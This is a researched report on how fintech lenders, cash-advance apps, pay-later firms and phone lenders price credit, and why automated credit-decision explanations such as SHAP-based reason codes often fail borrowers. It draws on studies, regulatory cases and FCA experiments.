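Price is easier to separate from risk in mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two US government-sponsored companies, buy or guarantee most ordinary US home loans and take on the risk of default. They charge lenders for that risk by a set formula, so two borrowers whom the formula rates the same cost the lender the same. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid higher rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk. They estimate that this costs minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

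The gaps were no smaller at fintech lenders than at other lenders on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans. On FHA-insured loans, fintech lenders had smaller gaps for loans made in 2009–2015 and for refinancing in 2018–2019. Software may have narrowed the gaps by removing a loan officer's discretion, but it did not eliminate them.

The gaps were widest in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. This is the closest these pricing studies come to measuring the effect of living in a poor area, but it is a weak proxy because many minority neighbourhoods are not poor. The wider gaps could be due to weaker competition between lenders or to residents comparing fewer offers. Either would also affect poor white borrowers in areas with few lenders.

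*Do Fintech Lenders Align Pricing with Risk?* (2025) covers 6.3 million mortgages from 2012 to 2020. Its researchers used machine learning to estimate each borrower's risk of default, then measured how much lenders' rates rose with that risk. Banks raised rates by 0.072 percentage points for each extra point of risk, other non-bank lenders by 0.054 and fintech lenders by 0.042. Compared with the average price for the same risk across the market, 32% of fintech loans were too cheap and 13.5% were too expensive. Fintech borrowers paid 0.08 percentage points less than that average, and bank customers paid 0.05 more.

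These results do not suggest that fintech mortgage lenders overcharge risky borrowers. As with personal loans, the lenders charged too little for extra risk, so safe customers were more likely to overpay. But a price that matches the market average can still be above cost. The pricing equation also does not control for the date of the loan, and mortgage rates changed a lot over those eight years, so some loans may look cheap only because the borrower signed in a year of low rates. Mortgage lenders also have less reason to price risk carefully than lenders that keep the personal loans they make, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bear the losses.

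### Loans since 2020

The loans Johnson and colleagues studied are now at least six years old, and newer evidence consists largely of averages and lenders' own comparisons. On the platform Coots and colleagues examined, the average APR rose from 19.6% on 2019 loans to 25.4% on loans accepted between 2021 and 2023. Higher costs could explain much of the increase, because lenders' own borrowing became more expensive in 2022 and 2023, and the later borrowers may have been riskier. Without repayment records for the newer loans, nobody can tell how much of the increase was markup.

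Upstart says in its *2022 Access to Credit Report* that its model approves 44% more people than a traditional model, at APRs 36% lower. Upstart built the traditional model itself, using six facts, including the FICO score, income and loan amount, and trained it on its own earlier loans. Like the figures Upstart reported to the CFPB, these do not show what a competitor would charge or what the loans cost to provide. If better data lower some low-score borrowers' rates, as Di Maggio and colleagues found, they may shrink the jump at 660, at least at one company.

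More sophisticated pricing could also make things worse for poorer borrowers. The University of Bath's *AI has the power to revolutionise lending* describes car-loan research in which an algorithm calculated the prices that would earn a lender the most, given how customers reacted to rates. Salespeople already charged the riskiest customers about 0.5 percentage points more than the safest. The algorithm would have charged them 1.07 points more and made loans slightly cheaper for everyone else. The calculation did not change what customers actually paid, and it sorted them by risk, not income. Still, it shows how a lender that replaces a crude score cutoff with a better model could charge vulnerable customers more.

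### Compared with what?

Nair and Beiseitov note that fintech loans generally have much lower APRs than payday loans, though their rates can still be very high. Anders and Skiba give a range of payday charges that starts at 15% every two weeks. At that rate, someone who borrows $500 and renews the loan for 12 weeks pays $450 in charges and still owes the $500. Borrowing $500 for 12 weeks at 36% a year, the effective ceiling in most states for the loans that Johnson and colleagues studied, would cost about $42. An eight-percentage-point overcharge would account for only about $9 of the $42.

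Most borrowers in that sample, however, had credit cards, so they were not choosing between an online loan and a payday loan. The safer nonprime group was using 63% of its credit limits. Suppose a woman owes $5,344 on a card at 24% and wants to clear the debt in three years. If she moves it to an online loan at 26.5%, she pays about $250 more. At 18.5%, she would save about $540, so the overcharge determines whether the loan helps her. Even a saving may not last, because Di Maggio and Yao found that online borrowers' debts soon grew again.

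Other people cannot get a loan elsewhere, and lower prices might mean they get fewer offers. *Regulating credit* (2025) compares US states with different rules for non-bank personal loans. Rate caps and tighter oversight reduced credit for people with credit scores below 660 or short credit histories, because lenders with the most advanced screening were the most likely to leave. Lenders can also leave when their costs rise. According to Nair and Beiseitov, fintech lenders made 1.9 million personal loans a quarter in 2022 but only 1.14 million in the second quarter of 2023, and some cut back on lending to poorer customers they had served. Credit unions, community banks and non-profit lenders remain an option, but they are slower and reach fewer people.

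A loan can therefore be overpriced and still be the best one available. Because a payday loan would cost ten times as much, a borrower has good reason to accept the online loan. But that comparison is a poor way to judge whether the online lender's price is fair, since almost any price would seem fair next to a payday loan's.

| Study | Group | Measure of overcharge | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
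| Johnson and colleagues | US online borrowers with scores of 600 or more, 2014–2020 | Rate above a line based on the safest prime loans | 4 points for the average nonprime borrower; 8 for those as safe as prime borrowers | Leaves out fees and lenders' costs; sorts people by score, not income |
| Coots and colleagues | Borrowers at one US platform, 2019 | Difference in the lender's yearly return | Women 0.8 points above men; Black borrowers 0.6–1.1 points below white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | Inferred race and sex; cannot detect a markup that everyone pays |
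| Bartlett and colleagues | Black and Latino mortgage borrowers, loans up to 2019 | Rate above that of white borrowers with equivalent risk | More than $450 million a year | Old loans; measures race, not poverty |
| *Do Fintech Lenders Align Pricing with Risk?* | US mortgage borrowers, 2012–2020 | Rate above or below the market average for the same risk | Fintech loans 0.08 points below; 13.5% of them overpriced | Market average may exceed cost; no control for loan date |

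## Cash-advance apps and small phone loans

The main study of online loan prices mostly left out poorer borrowers, many of whom need only small sums. In the United States, they may use an app that advances $50 or $100 until payday, or split a purchase into instalments at checkout. In Kenya, Nigeria, Malawi, Mexico and India, people borrow similar or smaller sums through their phones. These lenders mostly charge fees instead of interest, so their prices look small in dollars but very high as APRs.

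### What a $5 fee costs

Suppose a woman borrows $100 ten days before payday and pays a $5 fee to get the money immediately. The fee is 5% of the loan, and a year contains 36.5 ten-day periods, so the APR is 36.5 × 5%, or about 183%.

Lenders call this figure misleading because she pays $5 and does not keep the money for a year. The $5 may save her a much larger overdraft charge or late fee. The APR also rises when she borrows for less time. If payday is seven days away, the same $5 fee gives an APR of 261%.

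Critics use the APR because it puts loans of different lengths on the same scale, and because many customers borrow repeatedly. Workers in a 2024 CFPB study took an average of 27 advances a year. If each advance is $100 for ten days with a $5 fee, a worker pays $135 a year to borrow $100 for 270 days. Borrowing the same amount for that long on a credit card at 24% would cost about $18. The dollar fee is therefore the better guide to the cost of a single emergency loan, but the 183% APR fairly describes what a regular user pays.

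### How US cash-advance apps set limits and earn money

Some companies offer advances through employers and can see how much pay a worker has already earned. The CFPB's *Data Spotlight* (2024) studied these advances, which averaged $106, with an average express fee of $3.18. On a ten-day advance, that fee equals an APR of 109.5% (Money, *Why You Should Think Twice Before Requesting a Paycheck Advance*). Workers who can wait for the money often pay nothing, and the CFPB found that express transfers brought in 92.5% of fee revenue.

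The CFPB estimated that more than 7 million workers received about $22 billion through employer-linked advances in 2022. Fortune (2024) cites an estimate of $9.5 billion for the wider market in 2020, up from $3.2 billion in 2018. The two estimates may not cover the same companies, so they give only a rough idea of the growth.

Other apps deal directly with the public and usually ask customers to link a bank account. One example is Dave, a US company that advances up to $500. According to Dave's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its software uses the transactions in a customer's current account, not a credit score, to decide whether to make an advance and how large it can be. It forecasts the customer's next payday and schedules repayment for that date, on average about 12 days after the advance.

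Dave charges $5 or 5% of the advance, whichever is more. Since June 2025, new customers have also paid a $3 monthly membership fee, which covers budgeting tools as well. The next table shows the APR on a 12-day advance, with and without one month's membership.

| Advance | Fee | APR from the fee alone | APR with $3 membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5 | 304% | 487% |
| $100 | $5 | 152% | 243% |
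| $300 | $15 | 152% | 183% |

The smallest advances cost the most per dollar borrowed. The software probably gives people with low or irregular incomes the smallest limits, and if so, they pay the highest rates. In the second quarter of 2026, Dave removed the maximum fee for some customers, which raises the price of larger advances.

Dave's accounts show roughly how much of this price is markup. In the first half of 2026 it advanced about $4.4 billion and earned $278.5 million in advance fees, or 6.3 cents per dollar advanced. It set aside only 1.3 cents for losses. Its other running costs and interest came to 3.8 cents, and income from memberships and bank cards covered 1.2 cents of that. The break-even fee was therefore about 3.9 cents, leaving a markup of roughly $2.50 on a $100 advance.

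That markup is large, but even the break-even fee would give an APR of about 118% over 12 days. The estimate treats advertising and staff share awards as necessary costs, which favours the company. However, Dave began 2025 with accumulated losses of $152 million, which its investors would expect later profits to make up for.

Defaults explain little of the price. Only 1.69% of advances were 28 days overdue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dave (2026). Collecting repayment on payday helps the company get its money before the customer spends it. But a customer who repays $105 starts the next pay period $105 short and may need another advance. A lender can therefore have very low losses even if its customers are struggling.

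Apps that ask for tips are harder to compare. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, describes a $100 advance from EarnIn, a rival app, with a stated APR of 0%. An $11 tip and a $4 express fee raised the actual APR to 498%. California's regulator found that customers tipped 73% of the time when lenders asked, so tip income is fairly predictable even though each customer can refuse.

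The NCLC also puts the cost of an instant transfer at about 4.5 cents, while MoneyLion, another app, charges up to $8.99 to send $100 instantly. Almost all of the express fee is markup over the cost of the transfer, but an app that charges no interest also has to use that fee to cover defaults, staff and finding customers. In February 2025, Dave replaced its optional tips and express fees with the single mandatory fee. Its customers can no longer avoid paying, but they can see the price before they borrow.

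### Pay-later instalments

The Congressional Research Service's *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026) describes "pay in four", the most common pay-later loan, in which a shopper pays a quarter of the price at the checkout and the rest in three payments, one every two weeks. The lender's software approves or declines each purchase separately and often starts new customers with a low limit, which rises if they pay on time. Shops pay the lender a percentage of each sale, and some lenders also charge late fees.

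A shopper who pays on time generally borrows for free. If she splits a $100 purchase into four payments, she owes $75 for the first two weeks, $50 for the next two and $25 for the last two. A single $7 late fee would make the APR about 122%, because the debt is so small and short. Lenders can also charge fees under other names. Dave is testing a pay-in-four card that has no interest or late fees but charges instalment fees and a monthly participation fee.

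The Richmond Fed's *Buy Now, Pay Later* estimates that US pay-later loans reached $70 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.1% of credit card spending, after growing by roughly 20% a year since 2021. Evidence on how borrowers are coping comes mainly from surveys and lenders' records, which give different impressions.

The CFPB collected data for 2022 and 2023 from six large buy now, pay later (BNPL) lenders, according to Cooley's *BNPL Market Remains Strong, Per CFPB Report*. Late fees and charge-offs (debts that lenders stop expecting to collect) both declined, according to American Banker's *BNPL growing as charge-offs and late fees decline*. An industry group attributed the declines to better underwriting. But lenders often take instalments automatically from a debit card, so a shopper may pay the lender on time and then have too little left for the electricity bill.

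*A Loan in Every Cart* (2026), by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers, argues that pay-later lenders profit from families' financial desperation. It cites research showing that nearly half of Americans have used pay-later loans and that roughly half of users have been late with a payment. In a July 2026 poll that Protect Borrowers commissioned, 46% of users had used such loans for groceries, 42% for medical or dental care, 39% for utility bills and 33% for rent or other housing costs.

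The poll is good evidence that many people now borrow this way for necessities, but it does not show how often. It covers 438 likely voters who had used pay-later loans, so each percentage could be off by about five points. Late fees can fall even when many borrowers pay late, because a lender may forgive a late payment or charge nothing for it.

It is also unclear whether pay-later loans cause financial trouble or attract people already in it. The Richmond Fed notes that users tend to owe more on other unsecured debts but finds no clear evidence that pay-later borrowing is the cause. The Money Advice Trust (2026), which runs Britain's National Debtline, reports that 18% of people who sought help from the helpline in 2026 were struggling with pay-later debt, up from 3% in 2021. Their average pay-later debt was £1,029, which suggests that many had several loans at once. Part of the increase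 is due to the growth of the market. Since 15 July 2026, British lenders have had to check whether customers can afford these loans.

### Phone loans outside the United States

In many lower-income countries, few people have a credit record, so lenders use phone data instead. M-Shwari, which the phone company Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa launched in Kenya in 2012, scores borrowers partly on their use of airtime and mobile money (payments through a phone account). It charges 7.5% for a 30-day loan, an APR of about 91%, and borrowers who need another 30 days pay the fee again. Other lenders ask for access to the phone itself, as Indian apps did before Google restricted the practice. The Mexican lender that Burlando and colleagues studied charged up to five times M-Shwari's APR.

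These lenders typically start with a small loan and raise the limit when the customer repays. The first loan tests whether the customer will repay, and the lender loses only a few dollars if she doesn't. The lender profits from customers who repay and keep borrowing. A borrower may accept a high fee on a small loan she hardly needs in order to qualify for a larger one later.

Researchers have used lenders' approval rules, or changed them at random, to find out whether such loans help. *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack, 2021) compared Kenyans just above M-Shwari's credit-score cutoff with similar people just below it, who did not qualify for a loan. About 34% of those who qualified took a loan, and the loans did not replace other borrowing. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a setback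 such as an illness. The method only measures the effect on people close to the cutoff.

In Nigeria, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) persuaded a lender to approve some applicants at random, regardless of credit score. They report in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* that approved applicants felt better about their lives after about three months. The loans had no significant effect on income, spending, ability to cope with emergencies or women's economic power. The study could rule out large gains or losses on these measures, but not small ones. Larger loans did not improve well-being further, so part of the benefit may have come from knowing money was available.

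Neither result shows whether borrowers understood the price. In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson found that many borrowers in Malawi knew little about the terms of their phone loans and often paid late, which added to the cost. They then offered a randomly chosen group a short financial lesson by phone. The lesson improved people's knowledge of the loans, but demand rose. If borrowers had taken the loans only because they underestimated the price, better information should have reduced demand.

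The Malawi study also found no sign that access to the loans left people worse off. The three studies are fairly good evidence against the claim that small phone loans usually harm borrowers within a few months, but much weaker evidence about people who borrow repeatedly for years. They also compare getting a loan at the going price with not getting one, so they cannot show how much more a cheaper loan would have helped.

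### Promises of larger and cheaper loans

Repeat loans cost a lender less to make, so customers might expect to pay less for them. LendUp, a California online lender, based its marketing on this idea. It told customers that repaying on time and taking free financial courses would move them up the "LendUp Ladder" to larger loans at lower rates and help them build a credit record.

In 2016 the CFPB found that LendUp had not offered the better loans in many of the places where it advertised them, and had not reported repayments to credit agencies as promised. LendUp agreed to pay about $3.6 million in refunds and penalties. The CFPB sued again in 2021, alleging that the company had broken that agreement and had charged 140,000 repeat borrowers the same or higher rates after they reached a higher level of its loan program.

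In December 2021, LendUp agreed to stop making loans. The settlement set refunds at $40.5 million, but the company could not afford them and paid a $100,000 penalty. In 2024 the CFPB used its victims' fund to send nearly $40 million to about 118,000 customers, roughly $340 each. The case shows that a lender may not keep a promise of cheaper loans when its customers have few other places to borrow.

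Cash-advance apps have made similar promises about the size and speed of their advances. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, settled with Brigit. According to the FTC, Brigit had advertised instant advances of up to $250 to people who paid $9.99 a month. The FTC alleged that only about 1% of customers received $250 and about 20% received nothing, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Alleges FinTech Provider Engaged in Dark Patterns*. Customers with an unpaid advance could not cancel their membership, so the monthly charge continued while they struggled to repay.

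FloatMe advertised $50 cash advances but gave new customers $20 at most, according to the FTC's *FloatMe Complaint*. It told people who wanted more that an automated process would raise their limits over time, but no such process existed. Employees raised limits by hand in a few cases, using criteria the company did not disclose, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The FTC also alleged that FloatMe illegally refused advances to tens of thousands of people who lived on Social Security or other government benefits. The company and its founders settled for $3 million in January 2024 and agreed to set up a fair-lending programme.

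Cleo AI settled with the FTC for $17 million in March 2025. The agency alleged that Cleo promised customers advances of hundreds of dollars but gave almost none of them anything close to that. It also alleged that some customers paid extra for same-day money and still waited until the next day, including one who needed $35 immediately to buy food for her son. Brigit, FloatMe and Cleo all settled without a trial, so no court has ruled on these allegations.

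All three companies' refunds have since gone out or reached the payment stage, and they are small. The FTC (2024) planned to pay 1,818,930 Brigit customers, which works out at no more than $9.90 each. That is about the price of one month's membership, so a customer who had paid for a year would have got back less than a tenth of her fees. FloatMe's refunds went to 449,344 people, according to the FTC (2024), or at most $6.68 each. Cleo's 2,124,796 payments in October 2026 totalled over $15.8 million, about $7.40 each, according to Money Talks News' *Am I Getting an FTC Refund This Month?* (2026).

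The case against Dave is still open. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the company advertised up to $500 to people it described as "financially vulnerable" but offered few of them anywhere near that amount. The FTC also accused it of charging undisclosed fees and taking tips without consent. The U.S. Department of Justice took over the case in December 2024, and its *Amended Complaint* (2024) added the chief executive, Jason Wilk, as a defendant and asked for civil penalties.

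A judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit in September 2025, and Dave filed its answer the following month. The government was still pursuing the case in November 2026, according to the NCLC press release *Payday Loan App Dave Files National Bank Application* (Rouzer, 2026). Dave has since dropped the tips and express fees at issue, so the outcome may affect refunds and penalties more than what its customers now pay.

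Newer lawsuits challenge the price itself. Baltimore sued Dave in December 2025, alleging that its fees made the advances illegal high-interest loans (ABA Banking Journal, *Baltimore sues payday lender Dave Inc. over allegedly deceptive lending practices*, 2026). Dave replied that the city had exceeded its powers (Law360, *Payday Lender Says Baltimore Oversteps Its Power With Suit*). Rouzer reports that Baltimore and the district attorney of Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, who has also sued, allege APRs as high as 2,500%. An APR near that level would require something like a $5 fee on a $25 advance repaid after three days, which is far from the average advance.

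Colorado sued EarnIn in September 2026 (Pizzolato, 2026, *Colorado AG takes on EWA provider EarnIn*). The state alleges that EarnIn made illegal payday loans to tens of thousands of residents at APRs of 1,000% or more (Law360, *Colo. AG Accuses EarnIn Of Making Illegal Payday Loans*). EarnIn has sued Maryland, arguing that the state's ban on asking for tips violates the company's right to free speech (Law360, *Fintech EarnIn Sues Maryland Over Tip Ban, License Delay*). These cases depend partly on whether an advance legally counts as credit, which the companies dispute.

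## Why borrowers cannot tell how the model decided

A borrower faces three obstacles to learning how a lender's software reached its decision. The lender keeps the model secret. The model may combine so many facts that even its builders struggle to explain a particular decision. And the borrower receives only a short notice, which may mean little to her. Each obstacle can exist without the others, since a lender could publish a model too complex to understand or keep a simple one secret.

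### Secrecy, complexity and short notices

Lenders have reasons to keep their models secret, since rivals could copy a published model and applicants could learn which answers improve their chances. Researchers face the same secrecy. For example, the platform that Coots and colleagues studied withheld its risk score from them.

Some machine-learning models are hardly more complicated than a traditional scorecard, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview by the US non-profit research centre FinRegLab. The most complicated use hundreds or thousands of variables, including some the software creates itself, and the same fact may raise one applicant's risk and lower another's. Langenbucher writes in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* (2022) that bundles of correlated variables are often opaque "even for the decider".

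Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a credit market in which they knew how each fact affected default. They made a short credit history raise the risk of people who used little of their card limits and lower the risk of people who used more. In one comparison with people just below the cutoff for refusal, the length of one simulated applicant's credit history, more than 24 years, was the second-largest factor against the applicant, after late payments. A real person with a history that long who saw "length of credit history" on a refusal would reasonably suspect a mistake.

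In the United States, the notice usually lists up to four reasons, often in stock phrases that lenders call reason codes, such as "length of employment". Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, note that these phrases are easier to understand than the names of individual variables and help lenders avoid revealing competitively sensitive details. But they ask how much information is lost when a lender reduces 100, 1,000 or 10,000 variables to four reasons. An applicant who reads "length of employment" does not learn whether she needed six more months in her job or six more years, or whether more time there would have changed the decision.

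### How software finds the reasons

A lender can find its reasons for refusing someone by starting with a typical applicant and adding the facts about that person one at a time. The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. This is the total that a scorecard turns into a probability. In the invented example below, a typical applicant has a 10% risk of default.

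| Fact added | Change in log-odds | Running total | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | | −2.2 | 10% |
| High card use | +0.6 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Short credit history | +0.4 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Low bank balance | +0.3 | −0.9 | 29% |
| Steady income | −0.1 | −1.0 | 27% |

If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 20%, it turns this woman down. It gives high card use, short credit history and a low bank balance as its reasons because they raised her risk the most, and leaves out her steady income because it lowered her risk. These contributions add up in log-odds but not in percentages, so the effect of card use in percentage points depends on when the lender counts it. Card use raises her risk by seven percentage points if counted first and by ten if counted last.

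The order of the reasons also depends on whom the lender compares her with. Suppose it compares her with people it only just approved, whose risk is 13% (log-odds of −1.9). Many of them also use most of their card limits, so her card use now adds only 0.2, while her short history adds 0.5. Her bank balance and income count as before, and her predicted risk is still 27% (log-odds of −1.0), but card use has dropped from first place to third. US rules allow lenders to use either group.

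Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of comparison group matters, using 400 refusals in each of five simulation runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 random people from just below the cutoff, then with the 50 people from the same range whom the model treated as most similar. The main reason for refusal changed for 32% of applicants. When they kept the comparison group the same but replaced the model's risk estimates with the true risks, the main reason changed for only about 7%.

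The researchers chose the applicant with the 24-year history as an extreme case because the change was so large. The applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53% of a card limit of about $30,800. When the applicant was compared with the random group, late payments were the main reason for the refusal, and card debt counted slightly in the applicant's favour. The people in the similar group had all paid late too, but on average they used only 27% of their limits, so card debt became the main reason. A lender using the random group would in effect have advised the applicant to pay on time, while one using the similar group would have advised paying down the cards.

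### Overlapping facts and Shapley values

Overlapping facts make the ranking harder. Suppose a model adds 0.8 to the log-odds if an applicant's card records, loan records, or both show a late payment, and both of hers do. The software attributes the whole 0.8 to whichever set of records it adds first and nothing to the other.

Shapley values resolve this by averaging over every possible order, so each record gets 0.4. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings according to what each player adds, averaged over every order in which the team could form. Four facts can be added in 24 orders and 20 facts in more than two quintillion, so software uses shortcuts. The most widely used program is SHAP.

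Splitting an effect equally between related variables can push an important reason down the list. If two late-payment records together add 0.8, each is assigned 0.4 and ranks below high card use, which adds 0.6, although late payments had the larger effect. Lenders can avoid this by treating related variables as one factor, but that does not help when unrelated facts matter only in combination.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that a notice can leave out a factor whose correction would help the applicant more than correcting either of the factors it names. The paper uses a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. In its example, a short history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit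 applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to short history and card use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and applications. But correcting card use alone would lower the total by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the card balance was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Lenders could instead rank each factor by what would happen if only that factor changed. This works here but fails for the woman with two late-payment records. Correcting one record would leave the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of method must be justified by the purpose of the notice, but they do not propose a replacement.

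The way a lender codes its data can also change the explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a lender that keeps its model fixed but sorts ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" before running SHAP. In the example, the applicant's age then appears less important than when SHAP uses her exact age. A lender worried about a discrimination lawsuit could group ages this way to make age look less important.

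### Tests of the tools

Blattner and colleagues, a team from FinRegLab and Stanford, ran an early independent test of commercial explanation tools for lending. They built credit card models of varying complexity from credit records for 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 applicants whom one of the models would have refused. The task for five companies' tools and four free ones was to identify the four main drivers of each refusal.

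The researchers changed the named variables in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For some tools, changing the variables they named lowered the risk more than changing randomly chosen ones, while other tools did no better than chance. The successful tools all picked the variables with the largest positive SHAP values. Some of the weaker tools ignored whether a SHAP value was positive or negative, so they could name a fact that had helped the applicant. Others used LIME, a method that approximates the model around one applicant with a simpler model. These tools worked adequately on simple models but poorly on complex ones.

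Even accurate reasons were often poor advice. The researchers asked companies to suggest changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. These changes often failed to reverse a complex model's refusal unless they were very numerous or unrealistically large, because each variable had too small an effect. The study did not test the wording of notices because the credit agency that supplied the data had masked some variables' names. It also could not establish whether the tools found the true reasons, which nobody knows for real borrowers.

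A lender can often build several models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review, reports that explanations of such models often conflict about which facts matter. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that one model may deny a loan that an equally accurate one would approve. Even a flawless explanation of why a model refused an applicant could therefore leave her unaware that an equally accurate model would have accepted her.

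### Models that people can read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to use models that people can understand for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black-box ones. The best-known modern example is Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine. It learns a separate curve for each variable, such as one showing how risk changes as card use rises from 0% to 100% of the credit limit, and adds up the values from all the curves. The lender can read each variable's contribution directly off its curve. The model can also include terms for pairs of variables, such as a short credit history combined with high card use.

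Lenders may lose little accuracy by using such models. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2023 test in which they performed about as well as XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) makes the same claim more generally.

Older evidence seems less favourable to simple models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods, in which models that combine many predictors gained three to five AUC points. But the usual benchmark in this research is logistic regression, whose fixed weights cannot capture curved relationships, so both results can be right. At Upstart, the more complex method added about two points over a logistic regression that used the same extra data. A readable model might recover much of that gain,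 although a lender with thousands of overlapping variables would have thousands of curves, too many for anyone to take in.

Readable models also leave some of the earlier problems in place. When a model adds up each factor's contribution, the order in which the lender counts the factors no longer matters, but the lender still has to choose a comparison group. The borrower still sees the notice but not the model's curves.

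### What people do with an explanation

The largest experiment on explaining automated credit decisions comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications and asked them to imagine being the applicant. Participants knew that the algorithm deciding the applications could make mistakes, and they earned money for correctly accepting or challenging each decision.

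Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm had recorded a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it relied entirely on a real collection account and ignored the applicant's income of £180,000 and low card use. In the third, it did not consider the applicant's income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not use, with the sources and the averages for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the results for the first format and, for the other three, the difference from the first in percentage points.

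| | All data | Factors used | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but were worse at judging its decisions. They were also 16 to 18 points better at naming the most important factor, so misreading the explanations does not fully account for their worse judgment. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed that logic and stopped asking whether the logic made sense. The experiment did not test this idea directly.

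The trial's results may reveal little about poorer borrowers. Two of the three mistakes involved applicants with very high incomes, so the refusals looked odd to anyone who thought about them. Real applicants also know their own finances and have more at stake. The result that probably applies most widely is that almost everyone could spot wrong data when the explanation showed the data itself. A notice that lists only "collection account" is less helpful than one that also names the creditor and the amount.

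Smaller studies of other explanation formats are not much more encouraging. A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the decision, such as a card balance $2,000 lower. In a loan-decision experiment reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who saw counterfactuals understood the information less well than those who saw a list of factors. Eight participants found the list helpful, but 12 found it hard to understand. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports experts' views on what European data-protection law requires of explanations. One expert judged a format that explains a single decision with rules "too difficult for a random bank consumer".

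### The reasons cover risk, not price

Even a notice that every borrower understood would usually explain only which facts led the model to predict default. The list of reasons does not cover the lender's costs or markup, which also affect the price.

In the earlier example, a lender quoted two people with the same 10% default risk rates of 24.2% and 27.2% because only the first had other offers. If their credit files were identical, a perfect explanation of the risk model would give both the same reasons, so neither could learn from it that one was paying three percentage points more.

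The estimated risk itself would be more useful to borrowers. On a one-year loan at 27.2%, a lender that expects 10% of borrowers to default and repay nothing expects to collect $114.48 for every $100 it lends, which leaves $14.48 for costs and profit. At 24.2%, it expects to have $11.78 left. To work out the markup, borrowers would also need to know that the lender's costs are $10, and a lender has little reason to tell them.

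A lender may also use a separate model to set its markup, as Upstart does for its fees. An explanation of the model that predicts default would then leave out the part of the software that matters most to a borrower who suspects an overcharge. Langenbucher points out that lenders' business models range from market-priced credit to predatory lending. Lenders at both ends of that range could use the same risk estimate and send borrowers the same reasons.

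Borrowers who overpay often receive less explanation than people who were refused a loan. According to FinRegLab, US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but when a lender charges more because of a credit report, the borrower gets only the key factors that lowered her credit score. The lender's own model may have used many other facts.

The reasons a lender gives can still help a borrower spot an overcharge that results from overestimated risk. If they include a debt that is not hers, she can dispute the record and ask for a new quote. But if the data are correct and the model overestimates the risk of lending to people like her, as Coots and colleagues found for women on one platform, she would see only true facts about herself and could not tell that the model gave them too much weight.

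### Comparable offers as an alternative

A borrower might not need to understand the model if she could easily compare offers. If one lender offers her a loan at 27% and a rival quotes 22%, she learns more about her markup from the rival's quote than from any list of risk factors. But the quote only helps if she can tell which loan is cheaper.

*Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off* (Sheth, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), another FCA study, tested this with 14,766 UK adults. Each saw three pairs of loans and earned a bonus for picking the one that would cost less to repay in total. Some participants saw only the APR and length of each loan. More than 80% of them chose correctly when the loan with the lower APR was also cheaper overall, but only 17% did when it ran for longer and cost more in total. In this group, 61% picked the lower APR every time.

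Adding the total amount repayable raised the 17% by 53 percentage points and also improved results for the easier pairs. A short explanation of how APR and loan length work taught more people what APR means but did not help them choose. People could therefore use a plain figure without understanding the concept behind it. Adding monthly payments made participants more confident but no more accurate.

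The total is also an imperfect measure, because a loan with a lower total can have a much higher rate. A $1,000 loan costs about $230 in interest over one year at 40% and about $427 over five years at 15%. The one-year loan may also include a much larger markup, and its payments are $102 a month instead of $24, which many poorer borrowers could not manage. Participants in the experiment were told to assume that they could afford every payment, so the experiment left out the constraint that often decides which loan people take.

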